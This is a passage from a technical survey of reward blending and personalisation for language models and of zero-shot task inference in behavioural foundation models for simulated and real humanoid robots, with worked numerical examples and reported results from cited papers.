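In the four-answer example, the product favours the paragraph, which is the compromise answer, because its probability of 0.30 is above 0.243. If that probability were below 0.243, even the exact whole-answer product would favour the extremes.

Suppose three policies are scored on brevity and detail. The first always writes a single line and scores (10, 0), the second always writes a full page and scores (0, 10), and the third writes a paragraph and scores (4, 4). If brevity has weight $w$ and detail has weight $1-w$, the policies are worth $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two is always worth at least 5, so the third is never the best, just as no weights make the mixed seam the best choice at the mining robot's fork.

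At equal weights, the system could alternate between the two extremes and average (5, 5), but every answer would be either one line or a full page. A reader who wants a paragraph would never get one. An evaluator who looks only at average scores would still rate the alternation above the policy this reader wants, because (5, 5) is higher than (4, 4) on both counts.

The penalty softens the result. If the reference model gives all three answers the same probability and $\beta = 1$, the best policy for equal weights writes the paragraph about 16% of the time. If the reference model already writes the paragraph 80% of the time and splits the rest equally, the best policy writes it about 60% of the time. Tuning makes the paragraph less likely in both cases.

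As with the mixed seam, the user needs a different kind of reward, such as the lower of the two scores for each answer. According to *ParetoHqD* (2025), several rival methods reach only a narrow range of trade-offs because they rely on weighted sums.

Even a balance that weights can select may be hard to set precisely. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) cites a 1997 result that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced trade-offs. If the paragraph scored 7.5 on both counts, it would be the best choice for every $w$ between 0.25 and 0.75, so a slider with eleven settings from 0 to 1 would offer only three behaviours. *SURF* (2026) chooses weights that space the trade-offs more evenly. This helps only with trade-offs that some weighting can select.

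Equal changes in a model's share of a blend can also have different effects. In *MapReduce LoRA* (2025), which merges image generators, raising one model's share from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the blend's prompt-following score from 0.79 to 0.83. Raising the share to 0.4 brought no further gain, while the score for the other objective kept falling.

### How close blends come

Blending is attractive because it takes little compute and often performs nearly as well as a model trained for the chosen balance. Rame and colleagues tuned two copies of LLaMA-7b to write news summaries, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They compared averages of the two networks with models trained directly on different weightings of the two goals. They scored each method by the area between its set of trade-offs and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news summaries, averaging scored 0.367 and direct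 training 0.340. Averaging was slightly ahead on summaries of Reddit posts, at 1.176 against 1.186, and both scored 0.140 on image captions.

Averaging needed two training runs, while direct training needed one for every weighting. Rame and colleagues found that direct training needed far more than two runs to match averaging's mean performance across all possible weightings. Averaging also outperformed both original copies on some caption scores that were not weighted sums of the training rewards. However, Rame and colleagues accept that weighted sums cannot capture every human preference.

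In the tests by Shi and colleagues, mixing probabilities generally beat both parameter averaging and direct training on Reddit summaries. For an assistant that had to balance harmlessness and humour, direct training did better. They also blended three models with equal weights:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
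| Tuned for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Tuned for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Mixed probabilities | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Averaged parameters | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Shi and colleagues report a 12.8% improvement over parameter averaging. But the humour and harmlessness models on their own each have a higher average than either blend. This is consistent with the derivation, because the product maximises the reward minus the penalty, and the table leaves the penalty out. But it suggests that the average is a poor measure of what a user means by an equal balance. Both blends have positive scores for all three qualities, while the humour model's helpfulness score is negative.

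Hamidieh and colleagues made the most detailed comparison with direct training. They tuned copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, each on a single reward, and blended them by the product rule. For comparison, they trained other models directly on the combined rewards. When the rewards came from learned reward models, the blends achieved 78% to 108% of the reward gain from direct training. On mathematics problems, where the rewards were correctness and length, the blends came within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained models' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length. The best single model could differ from them by 10 points or 88 tokens.

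Blends of models tuned on simple text measures, such as readability or vocabulary, were too weak at first, especially when they combined many rewards. If four models change by the same amount in unrelated directions, averaging their changes gives a change only half as large as each one. The training methods in these tests were unaffected by the scale of the reward, so a directly trained model changed about as much as a single tuned model. After Hamidieh and colleagues scaled up the blend to compensate, it recovered 83% to 100% of the gain.

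A similar reward doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. When the models had learned by generating their own answers, the blend was closer than the reference model to the directly trained model for all 32 combined rewards. When they had learned from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, this was true for only 13 of 32, although the rewards were again close. Direct training also varies from run to run. On nine combined rewards, the blend and a second training run had the same median error, but the second run was closer on six.

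Newer methods add some training to improve the blend. *Bone Soups* (2025) tunes the starting models on combinations of rewards before averaging them. In one test on Reddit summaries, it clearly beat both the original averaging method and multi-objective decoding. A single model trained to take the desired scores in its prompt covered a larger area of trade-offs, but it offered only six distinct trade-offs and was harder to control. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes HoE, a method that freezes the tuned models and trains only small networks that set the mix.

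Hamidieh and colleagues also tested rewards that were not weighted sums of the existing ones. They took ten models, each tuned with a different reward model, and held out each in turn. The other nine rewards explained a median of 50% of the variation in the held-out reward, but the changes in the other nine models explained 88% of the variation in the held-out model's change. An intended reward can therefore be far from any weighted sum of the available rewards, even when the behaviour it produces is close to what a blend of the available models can express.

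To predict when blending will work, they measured how much of the variation in a new reward the existing models could explain on prompts held out from the fit. They counted a blend as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain and was no closer to the directly trained model than the reference model was. Blending failed in 3 of the 23 cases that passed their test and in 15 of the 27 that didn't. If the score is low, a system could warn the user or request a new model.

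The score was near zero for one set of reward models that largely agreed with each other, even though the blends recovered more than half of the gain. It can also miss a rare answer with an unusually high reward if that answer never appears in the sample. Like the reward residual, it cannot help if the user has only set a slider to "equal".

### People as weights on a few rewards

Instead of asking users to set weights, a system can infer them from their choices. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn a few rewards that all users share and represent each person by a list of weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) writes the model as

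$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V\, w_u$$

where $e(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that represents question $x$ and answer $y$. Each column of $V$ turns that list into one shared reward. These rewards are the reward features, and $w_u$ is the task vector for user $u$. The system fits the weights to pairs of answers, on the assumption that a larger difference in reward makes a user more likely to prefer the better answer.

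A new user needs to supply very little data because the shared rewards are already in place. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) infer a person's weights from ten responses. In tests with people, the personalised answers won 67% of comparisons with the default answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. This is good evidence that a few weights can improve on no personalisation, but it doesn't show how close the answers come to those of a model trained for one person.

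The system can learn only the distinctions that its training users reveal. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines when people's choices contain enough information to identify the directions that matter, and the condition given in its title is user diversity. If everyone in the data who likes short answers also likes plain language, the system cannot separate the two preferences, and it may give poor answers to a specialist who wants short, technical ones.

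Other users have preferences that no weights on the learned rewards describe. One example is the reader who always prefers the (4, 4) paragraph to both the (10, 0) line and the (0, 10) page. Nonnegative weights can match at most one of those two preferences. Weights of −1 and −1 fit the recorded choices perfectly, since they make the paragraph worth −8 and the extremes −10. But a long, empty answer, which is neither brief nor detailed, would be worth 0, so the system would rate it above the paragraph.

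Average accuracy can hide such users. A system that predicts 90% of choices correctly for 95% of users and does no better than chance for the rest still has an average accuracy of 88%. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) therefore reports accuracy for each user as well as the average, and checks whether a method protects minority viewpoints. It also tests whether personalisation damages the model's reasoning or safety, an effect it calls the "personalization tax".

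*PAFO* (2026), which studies fairness between users, measures how often other users agree with a person's choices and treats the 15% with the least agreement as the minority. This identifies rare preferences, which are not always the ones that weights fit badly. A preference for extremely brief answers may be rare, but a high weight on brevity describes it well. A preference for medium-length paragraphs could be common and still be impossible to represent with weights. To find users whose preferences are fitted badly, the system has to check its predictions against choices it did not use to fit the weights, which it cannot do if it has only ten responses and uses them all for the fit.

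## Zero-shot control of simulated robots: rewards outside the learned features

For most of the libraries described so far, people chose the reward features or the training goals. A behavioural foundation model learns its features and policies from recordings of a robot's movements, before it receives any reward. A user can then supply a reward function for a new task and get a policy within seconds, which researchers call zero-shot reinforcement learning. The learned features still limit which rewards the model can represent, and because nobody chose them, the user has no list of what they measure.

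### From recordings to policies

The recordings contain states and actions but no rewards, and often come from an exploration program that seeks out unfamiliar states. From these recordings, the model learns $d$ features $\phi(s)$ for each state $s$, with $d$ often between 50 and 100. It then draws random task vectors $w$, treats $\phi(s) \cdot w$ as the reward, and trains a policy $\pi_w$ to maximise it. A single network takes both the state and the task vector as inputs, so the policy library holds a policy for every task vector, and the composition rule only has to look up the right one.

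When a user supplies a reward function, the system applies it to a sample of recorded states and finds the task vector by least squares. If the reward lies in the reward span and training was perfect, the policy for that task vector is optimal. With perfect training, an inadequate library or a weak composition rule can't cause a miss, but missing data or a reward residual (the part of the reward outside the span) still can.

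Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, tested four of these models. Two of them use the forward-backward representation, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021. It is based on the successor measure, the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits discounted:

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s') = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(S_{t+1} = s' \mid s, a, \pi)$$

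The value of an action under any reward is the sum over all states $s'$ of the expected visits times the reward there. A table of $M$ for every pair of states would be far too large, so the model approximates it with two networks that each output $d$ numbers:

$$M^{\pi_w}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,w) \cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is the share of the recordings in state $s'$. The forward network $F$ summarises where the policy will go after the action, and the backward network $B$ summarises the state it might reach. Multiplying by the reward and adding up over $s'$ gives

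$$Q_r^{\pi_w}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,w) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[B(s')\,r(s')]$$

The system therefore uses $w = \mathbb{E}_\rho[B(s)\,r(s)]$ as the task vector, and the policy takes the action with the largest $F(s,a,w) \cdot w$.

The user's reward affects the robot only through these $d$ averages. If some part of the reward averages to zero when multiplied by each output of $B$, that part has no effect on the robot's behaviour. The averages are the least-squares solution for a rescaled version of $B$, so this shortcut loses the same information as an explicit fit.

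### Why the residual is a poor guide

Suppose the recordings cover 100 states equally, and one state pays 1 while the others pay nothing. If the only feature is a constant, least squares gives it a weight of 0.01. The mean squared error is

$$\frac{0.99^2 + 99 \times 0.01^2}{100} = 0.0099$$

The fitted reward is the same in every state, so the robot gets no more reward for moving than for staying where it is, even though the fit looks close.

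As in the item-collecting example, the problem would show up in the share of variation that the fit explains, which is zero here. But a high share doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Suppose instead that the left half of a room has 50 states, one with a reward of 2 and the rest with a reward of 1, and that states in the right half have no reward. With a constant and a feature that marks the left half, the fit explains 96% of the variation. Every state on the left has a fitted reward of 1.02, so the robot can settle anywhere on that side and get half the reward it could have got.

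Conversely, the fitted reward can be far off without changing the best policy. Suppose again that one state, the goal, has a reward of 1, and that the only feature marks the goal and two states with no reward. The robot can't reach those two, but they appear in the recordings because the simulator sometimes started an episode there. Least squares gives the feature a weight of 1/3, the average reward of the three marked states. The fitted reward at the goal is too low by 2/3, but the best policy is the same because the goal is still the only state with a reward that the robot can reach.

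| Features | Mean squared error | Variation explained | Largest error | Long-run reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0099 | 0% | 0.99 | 0 in 99 of 100 states |
| Constant and left half | 0.0098 | 96% | 0.98 | 1 out of a possible 2 |
| Goal and two unreachable states | 0.0067 | 33% | 0.67 | 1 out of a possible 1 |

A robot's behaviour depends on how the rewards of the states it can reach compare. Least squares minimises the average squared error over all recorded states, including ones the robot will never visit, and gives an error at the best state the same weight as an equal error at a bad one.

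### Fitting the order of the rewards

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove a bound that takes account of where the robot goes. Let $r$ be the intended reward and $\tilde r$ the fitted one, with best policies $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\tilde r}$. Then

$$V_r^{\pi_r} - V_r^{\pi_{\tilde r}} \le \|\Delta M\|_1 \cdot \|\tilde r - r\|_\infty$$

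where $V$ is the expected return from the start, $\|\Delta M\|_1$ is the total difference between the two policies' expected visits, taken from the worst starting state, and $\|\tilde r - r\|_\infty$ is the largest reward error.

The proof starts from the loss on the left, which equals the difference in visits multiplied by the intended reward. The intended reward is the fitted reward minus the error, so the loss has one part from each. The retrieved policy is the best one for the fitted reward, so the fitted reward's part can't be positive. The loss is therefore at most the part that comes from the error.

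Each policy's discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the difference is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$. The new bound is therefore never looser than the residual term in the bound for GPI, and it can be much tighter. For the feature that marks two unreachable states, both policies visit the same places, so the bound is zero despite the error of 2/3. However, calculating the bound for a new task requires knowing where the best policy would go, so it helps to explain losses but can't be used to certify a particular policy.

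Tu and colleagues therefore look for something the system can calculate. They reason that the best policy mostly visits high-reward states, and that rewards with a similar ranking tend to produce similar behaviour. Their method, BLS, improves the task vector in four steps:

1. Divide the scored states into a high-reward set $G$ and a low-reward set $N$. If the reward is given only for success, $G$ contains the successful states. Otherwise it contains the top 5%.
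2. Find the least-squares task vector $\tilde w$.
3. Adjust $w$ by gradient descent to reduce the loss below.
4. Rescale $w$ to a fixed length after each adjustment.

$$\log \sum_{s \in G} e^{-\phi(s) \cdot w} + \log \sum_{s \in N} e^{\phi(s) \cdot w} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[(\phi(s) \cdot w - \phi(s) \cdot \tilde w)^2\right]$$

The first term raises the fitted reward of high-reward states, mostly those where it is lowest. The second lowers the fitted reward of low-reward states where it is too high. The third keeps the new fitted reward close to the old one, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The adjustment takes about a second on one graphics card.

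An invented example shows why this can help. There are again 100 states and one goal, but each state has two features. Least squares gives a decoy state a higher reward than the goal:

| State | Features | Intended reward | Least-squares fit | Alternative fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Decoy | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Each of the other 98 | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
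| Mean squared error | | | 0.0077 | 0.0094 |

The second feature separates the goal from the decoy, but the other 98 states share it, so least squares keeps its weight close to zero. The alternative task vector, proportional to (1, 4), has a higher error but gives the goal the highest reward, so the robot goes there. The fitted rewards are small, but only their proportions affect the policy.

### How much BLS gained, and where it lost

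Tu and colleagues first tested BLS on OGBench, a set of tasks in which a simulated ant finds its way through mazes or a robot arm moves objects. They used five methods of learning features. When the models received the robot's state directly, BLS raised the average success rate for every method, by between 2.5 and 12.7 percentage points. With camera images, the gains were between 0.1 and 6.0 points.

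One test varied the number of features on a medium-sized ant maze. Least squares succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features but 9.2% with 500, while BLS stayed between 79.6% and 87.7% with 25 to 1,000 features. More features normally allow a closer fit, so this is good evidence that a larger reward span doesn't guarantee better coverage. However, the number of scored states stayed the same, so least squares also had less data per weight as features were added.

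On the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker and a running cheetah, BLS raised the average return from 563 to 619. When results were averaged over four feature-learning methods, BLS did better on 18 of the 20 tasks. The individual results included many small losses, with the return falling in 23 of the 80 combinations of task and method, including half of the 20 that used forward-backward features. The average for those features still rose, largely because of a few big gains, such as an increase from 397 to 862 on a task where a point has to move in a square.

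In HumEnv, which simulates a humanoid, BLS improved on least squares in 42 of 45 tasks. Averaged over five pretrained models, it raised the return from 0.496 to 0.648 of an expert's. An older rule that gives more weight to high-reward states already reached 0.613, so the gain over existing practice is much smaller than the gain over least squares. When BLS started from that rule's task vector, it reached 0.700.

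Some losses were substantial. In one of the large ant mazes, success with forward-backward features fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. With another set of features, success at moving a single cube fell from 19.5% to 13.3%. Across the four feature-learning methods, the walker also did slightly worse at standing and running.

The ranking of rewards doesn't fully determine behaviour. Suppose a robot can stay where it is and receive a reward of 1 per step, or walk for five steps without reward to a place where it will receive 2 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying is worth 10 and walking is worth 11.8. If the fitted rewards are 1 and 1.5, the ranking is the same but walking is worth only 8.9, so the robot stays. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the link between ranking and behaviour but did not prove it. They also found that $\lambda$ should be small when only success is rewarded and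 large when most states give some reward.

BLS improves the task vector but doesn't show the user when the vector is bad. The system could use the fitted rewards from BLS as a warning sign, by checking whether any low-reward state has a fitted reward at least as high as that of a high-reward state. With the constant feature, all 100 states would tie, and a warning would be justified. But the feature that marks two unreachable states would also trigger a warning, even though the robot behaves perfectly in that case.

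Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, also improve the task vector using recordings alone. Their method, ZOL, estimates how much more often a policy would visit each recorded state and action than the recordings did. It then reweights the recorded rewards to predict the policy's return. For a forward-backward model, this ratio of visits is approximately $(1-\gamma)\,\bar F_w \cdot B(s,a)$, where $\bar F_w$ is the average output of $F$ at the start of an episode. The predicted return is then

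$$(1-\gamma)\,\bar F_w \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[B(s,a)\,(r - \bar r)\right]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average recorded reward. In this formula, the reward again matters only through its averages with $B$, so whatever least squares left out stays out. Asadulaev and colleagues also make the ratios positive, rescale them and limit their size, which breaks the exact equivalence and could let some of the lost information back in.

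ZOL mainly helps by favouring policies that stay close to the recordings, where the model's predictions are more reliable. In the OGBench tests by Tu and colleagues, its average success rate was about the same as that of least squares, 40.2% against 40.8%. It did much better at arranging objects in a scene and worse in most of the mazes. ZOL returns the task vector with the best predicted result but doesn't indicate whether that result is good enough.

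### Finding a better task vector by trial

Sikchi and colleagues asked whether these models already contain better policies than the ones least squares retrieves. They split the value of a policy into two parts:

$$Q_r^{\pi_w}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi_w}(s,a) \cdot \tilde w + Q_{r - \phi \cdot \tilde w}^{\pi_w}(s,a)$$

The model can already calculate the first part. The second part is the reward residual summed over the states the policy will visit, which is more relevant than the residual's average over the recordings. The first method, ReLA, lets the robot act, records the rewards it receives, and trains a small network to predict the second part. It then adjusts the task vector to increase the total, leaving the policies unchanged.

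Their other method, LoLA, starts the robot several times from the same state with slightly different task vectors, lets it act for 50 to 250 steps, and shifts the task vector towards those that produced more reward. It doesn't train the extra network, but it requires a simulator that can return the robot to an earlier state, which is rarely possible with a real robot.

Across 64 tasks, the two methods improved on the least-squares policies by 10% to 40% within a few dozen episodes. LoLA improved steadily, while ReLA often got worse at first, especially when steering a point through a maze. So the expressible set can contain a good policy for a reward outside the reward span. Hamidieh and colleagues found something similar when blending language models.

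Sikchi and colleagues also searched for task vectors over three million training steps, using either the true reward or the fitted one. Searches with the true reward consistently found better policies. When the robot collected new experience and optimised the fitted reward, its performance sometimes fell below that of the original policy. The researchers suggest that the fitted reward becomes less accurate in states absent from the recordings. If so, a small residual on the recordings is weak evidence that the fitted reward will be accurate in the states a new policy visits.

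Trial and error depends on receiving useful rewards early. In OGBench, the robot earns a reward only for success. Tu and colleagues gave ReLA and LoLA 20 episodes per task, and both did worse than the least-squares policies they started from. Their average success rates were 20.8% and 27.7%, against 28.7% for least squares and 35.1% for BLS. A likely reason is that all task vectors earn the same reward until one reaches the goal.

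Some users can't score a large sample of recorded states in advance. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, describe OpTI-BFM, which learns the task vector from the rewards it receives while acting. It keeps a running least-squares estimate $\hat w$ and a region of plausible task vectors around it. The following matrix determines the region's size in each direction:

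$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i \le t} \phi(s_i)\,\phi(s_i)^\top$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable. At each step, the system chooses the task vector with the highest

$$\psi(s,w) \cdot \hat w + \beta_t \sqrt{\psi(s,w)^\top V_t^{-1} \psi(s,w)}$$

The first term is the expected return, and the second is a bonus for policies that would visit features the system has seen little of. In tests with the walker, the cheetah and a four-legged robot, OpTI-BFM matched a least-squares baseline within five episodes, or 5,000 scored steps, while the baseline used 50,000 scored states. Rupf and colleagues call the baseline the "Oracle", but it has the same reward span, so matching it doesn't mean that the robot does what the user wants.

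The region of plausible task vectors shrinks in the same way whether or not the reward fits, because $V_t$ contains only features, not rewards. A small region is therefore not evidence that the system has interpreted the request correctly. With the constant feature, 10,000 steps would reduce the range of plausible weights to roughly a hundredth of its original width. The system would then estimate the weight correctly, at 0.01, with almost no uncertainty, even though the feature is useless.

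The theory has a similar limitation. When the reward lies in the span, the total loss over $n$ episodes grows no faster than about $d\sqrt{n}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. If the fitted reward can be wrong by up to $\zeta$, the bound gains a term proportional to $\zeta n d$, and the bound on the average loss no longer shrinks towards zero, however long the robot practises. Rupf and colleagues show how to widen the region to allow for this error, but the system would have to know $\zeta$ in advance.

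Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, use almost the same selection rule in a 9-by-9 grid with nine features. Their agent learned to maximise the reward after 100 to 150 steps, but all the test rewards came from the reward span. In one version, where each feature marked a cluster of squares, the agent entered every cluster but had no reason to visit the far corners of each one, because all squares in a cluster count the same.

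Bagot and colleagues point out that this can help because the agent doesn't waste time on distinctions that its policies can't use. But it also makes it harder to discover that the features don't fit the user's reward. If that reward is in one of those areas, the agent may never see it, and the features may perfectly fit the rewards it does see. Bagot and colleagues write that "we cannot proceed" if the features do not encode the reward, but their method cannot detect when this is the case.

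### Features that grow alike

All of these methods take the features as given. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) study how features can become less useful during training. They start with a simple method that learns features by predicting the next state's features from the current ones and the action. A model could make perfect predictions by giving every state the same features, but those features couldn't be used to tell rewards apart. Standard precautions prevented a complete collapse, but the states' features still grew more alike during training.

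This shrinks the reward span in practice, even when its number of dimensions stays the same. Suppose the second feature equals the first plus 0.01 times some useful quantity $u$, which varies about as much as the first feature. Then

$$w_1 \phi_1 + w_2 \phi_2 = (w_1 + w_2)\,\phi_1 + 0.01\,w_2\,u$$

The span still contains the reward $u$, with weights of −100 and 100. But $u$ outweighs the first feature only if the two weights almost cancel, which happens for about 0.3% of randomly chosen task vectors. The model is therefore rarely trained to maximise $u$, and small errors in the fitted weights would make the first feature outweigh $u$.

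The remedy in Jajoo and colleagues' method, RLDP, is an extra penalty during training:

$$\left\|\mathbb{E}[\phi(s)\,\phi(s)^\top] - I\right\|_F^2$$

The penalty sums the squared differences between the average product of each pair of features and its target, which is 1 for a feature paired with itself and 0 for two different features. Two identical features with an average square of 1 add 2 to the penalty, because the pair is counted in both orders. Even a small weight on this penalty stopped the features from becoming alike and improved the average return.

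RLDP did about as well as more complicated methods on the DeepMind Control Suite and the humanoid tasks, though the results varied. With 512 features, RLDP had a return of 733 when the four-legged robot had to jump, against 567 for the forward-backward model. When the walker had to flip, RLDP had a return of 493 and the forward-backward model 977.

RLDP's advantage was clearer with recordings that cover few situations. RLDP learns its features only from recorded actions, whereas many other methods learn theirs by predicting what a policy will do, which can involve actions that the recordings don't contain. With narrow recordings of a cheetah, a hopper and a walker, RLDP outperformed every other method on five of the six tasks. All the methods compared had a penalty that kept their policies close to the recorded behaviour.

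More varied features make a reasonable fit to an arbitrary reward more likely, but they don't show whether a particular reward has one. RLDP's theoretical guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The penalty can be zero even when the features leave out the quantity a user cares about.

### Comparing the predicted return with the actual one

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) shows that a retrieved policy's predicted return can be a badly misleading guide to its actual return. When Jeen trained forward-backward models on smaller or poorer sets of recordings of a point moving through a maze, their predicted values went up, while the actual returns were low. Jeen also removed every leftward action from the recordings. The standard model then overestimated the value of the missing actions and failed to reach either of two goals. A version that lowers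 the value of unrecorded actions reached both.

Even with perfect predictions, the formula $\psi \cdot \tilde w$ gives the return under the fitted reward, not the intended one. The equation from Sikchi and colleagues suggests a better test. If the features are predicted correctly, the actual return minus the predicted return equals the residual summed along the robot's path. A system that receives rewards while it acts could measure this difference in a few episodes, but none of the methods above uses it to warn the user.

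The test would work for some of the invented examples but not for others. Once the robot has settled somewhere, its rewards per step are as follows:

| Features | Predicted reward | Actual reward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and decoy (least squares) | 0.39 | 0 | 1 |
| Goal and two unreachable states | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 0.01 | 0 in 99 of 100 states | 1 |
| Constant and left half | 1.02 | 1 | 2 |

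A robot that goes to the decoy earns much less than predicted, so a warning would be justified. With the feature that marks two unreachable states, the robot earns more than predicted, so a system that warned only about shortfalls would correctly give no warning. With the constant feature, the difference between predicted and earned reward is only 0.01, which would be easy to miss among noisy rewards.

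The robot in the left half of the room receives almost exactly the return the model predicted, so the test detects no problem. Comparing predicted and actual returns can reveal that a predicted reward is missing, but not that there is a better reward somewhere the robot never tried. In this case, the user's reward function would reveal the problem if the recordings include the state with a reward of 2. The system could look up the recorded states with the highest intended rewards and check whether the retrieved policy visits them. This check would also raise some false alarms, because the robot may be unable to reach such a state or have another good reason to avoid it.

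## Asking a humanoid for a manner of moving

A user who wants a robot to reach a place or hold a speed can usually write a reward function for it, but writing one for a manner of moving is harder. For example, a reward for walking slowly with the head low only partly describes walking as if tired, because a simulated humanoid could also earn it by creeping along on bent knees. Recent humanoid controllers fill in such details from recordings of people, which makes most movements look human but gives the user little control over the manner.

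### Policies shaped by human movement

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta Motivo, a behavioural foundation model for a simulated human body. It combines the forward-backward representation with 8,902 motion-capture clips, which total about 29 hours and range from a few seconds of running to several minutes of dancing. The clips show how the body moved but not which commands would make the simulated joints move that way, so the model can't copy actions from them.

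Training repeats these steps:

1. Give each clip a task vector by averaging the backward features $B(s)$ over its states.
2. Let the humanoid act in the simulator under various task vectors, and update the forward and backward networks from what happens.
3. Train another network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $D(s,z)$ that a state came from a clip with task vector $z$ and not from the humanoid.
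4. Train a value function $Q_D$ to predict the discounted total of $\log \frac{D}{1-D}$, which is high when the humanoid's states resemble those in the clip.
5. Adjust the policy to increase

$$F(s,a,z) \cdot z + \alpha\, Q_D(s,a,z)$$

The first term is the return under the reward for $z$, and the second pulls the policy towards recorded human movement. Suppose one way of walking has a return of 10 and a human-likeness value of −4, and another has 9 and 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the totals are 8 and 9, so the policy learns the second. Meta Motivo is therefore designed to give up some reward for human-likeness, which biases its expressible set towards the recorded movements. This helps with an incomplete request such as "walk slowly with your head low", because the policy tends to carry it out in a human way. Without the motion data, the forward-backward algorithm achieved only about a tenth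 of the best return and reached none of the target poses.

Users can prompt Meta Motivo with a reward function, a target pose or a reference motion. Tirinzoni and colleagues tested all three against algorithms that train separately for each task. On 45 rewards, Meta Motivo earned 61% of the return of TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It reached the target pose in 48% of attempts. It followed 83% of the motion clips held out of training, while a method trained on each clip individually followed 94%. A network with more than ten times as many parameters raised the three scores to 72%, 66% and 84%.

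The scores of the smaller network varied widely between kinds of movement:

| Kind of task | Share of TD3's return |
|---|---|
| Standing | 89% |
| Walking and running | 87% |
| Sitting, lying and other ground positions | 71% |
| Moving with the body low | 67% |
| Raising the arms | 57% |
| Crawling | 48% |
| Rotating | 40% |
| Jumping | 38% |
| Handstand | 16% |

The humanoid did worse with precise requests than with broad ones. It earned about 70% of TD3's return when prompted with rewards for sitting or lying on the ground, but when the prompt was an exact pose, it never reached any of the four lying or three sitting poses, all of which TD3 reached every time.

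The number of features mattered too. With 32 or 64 features, the model didn't learn the hardest movements at all, such as cartwheels, backflips and some yoga poses. Results improved up to about 256 features and got worse at 512. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to settings that didn't suit so many features.

They report that the model struggles with movements far from the recordings, including movements on the ground, and that it sometimes moves unnaturally, particularly when falling or standing. Standing has the highest score in the table, so a high return does not guarantee natural movement. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025), however, credits the system with "ensuring motion naturalness".

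### On a real robot

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) brought this approach to the Unitree G1, a real humanoid robot with 29 joints, in *BFM-Zero*. They trained the model in simulation with 40 motion recordings, each several minutes long. To prepare it for the hardware, they penalised movements that could damage the robot and varied conditions such as friction and the weight of the robot's parts. The robot could then follow dances and several styles of walking. It could also walk backwards with raised arms when the team summed the reward for walking backwards and the reward for raising the arms.

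In one experiment, Li and colleagues computed task vectors for the same arm-raising reward from different random samples of recorded states, and the robot raised its arms in visibly different ways. All of these motions fit the reward, so a user who wanted a particular one would get it only by luck.

When the robot was given a target pose that it could not physically reach, it also settled into a natural posture close to the target. Li and colleagues present this as a strength, and it is safer than straining towards an impossible pose, but the robot gives no signal that it is only approximating the request. An observer can notice this by comparing the robot's posture with a picture of the target, which isn't possible for an instruction such as "as if tired" because it comes with no picture.

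Sikchi and colleagues found that a library can contain a better policy than the one the prompt retrieves. Standing on one leg with an extra 4 kg on its torso, their robot lost its balance within 5 seconds. After they searched in simulation for a better task vector, the robot stayed up for more than 15 seconds with the same network. But a better task vector can't supply a movement that the library lacks, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's range depends on the motions used in training.

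### Manners that no step-by-step reward can single out

Even with perfect features, a reward prompt could not elicit some manners of moving. Suppose the humanoid walks laps around a room with two pillars and can pass each one on the left or right. The user wants it to keep to the same side throughout, and doesn't mind which. The state includes which pillar comes next but not which side the humanoid chose last time.

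Let $a_L$ and $a_R$ be the rewards for passing the first pillar on the left and right, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ the rewards at the second. If we ignore discounting, the four possible policies earn the following on each lap:

| Policy | Reward per lap | Same side? |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | $a_L + b_L$ | Yes |
| Always right | $a_R + b_R$ | Yes |
| Left, then right | $a_L + b_R$ | No |
| Right, then left | $a_R + b_L$ | No |

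The first two totals have the same sum as the last two, $a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R$. The two consistent policies therefore can't both beat the two inconsistent ones. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, so are the other two, and so is any policy that picks a side at random. The sums still match under discounting, which changes how much each pillar counts.

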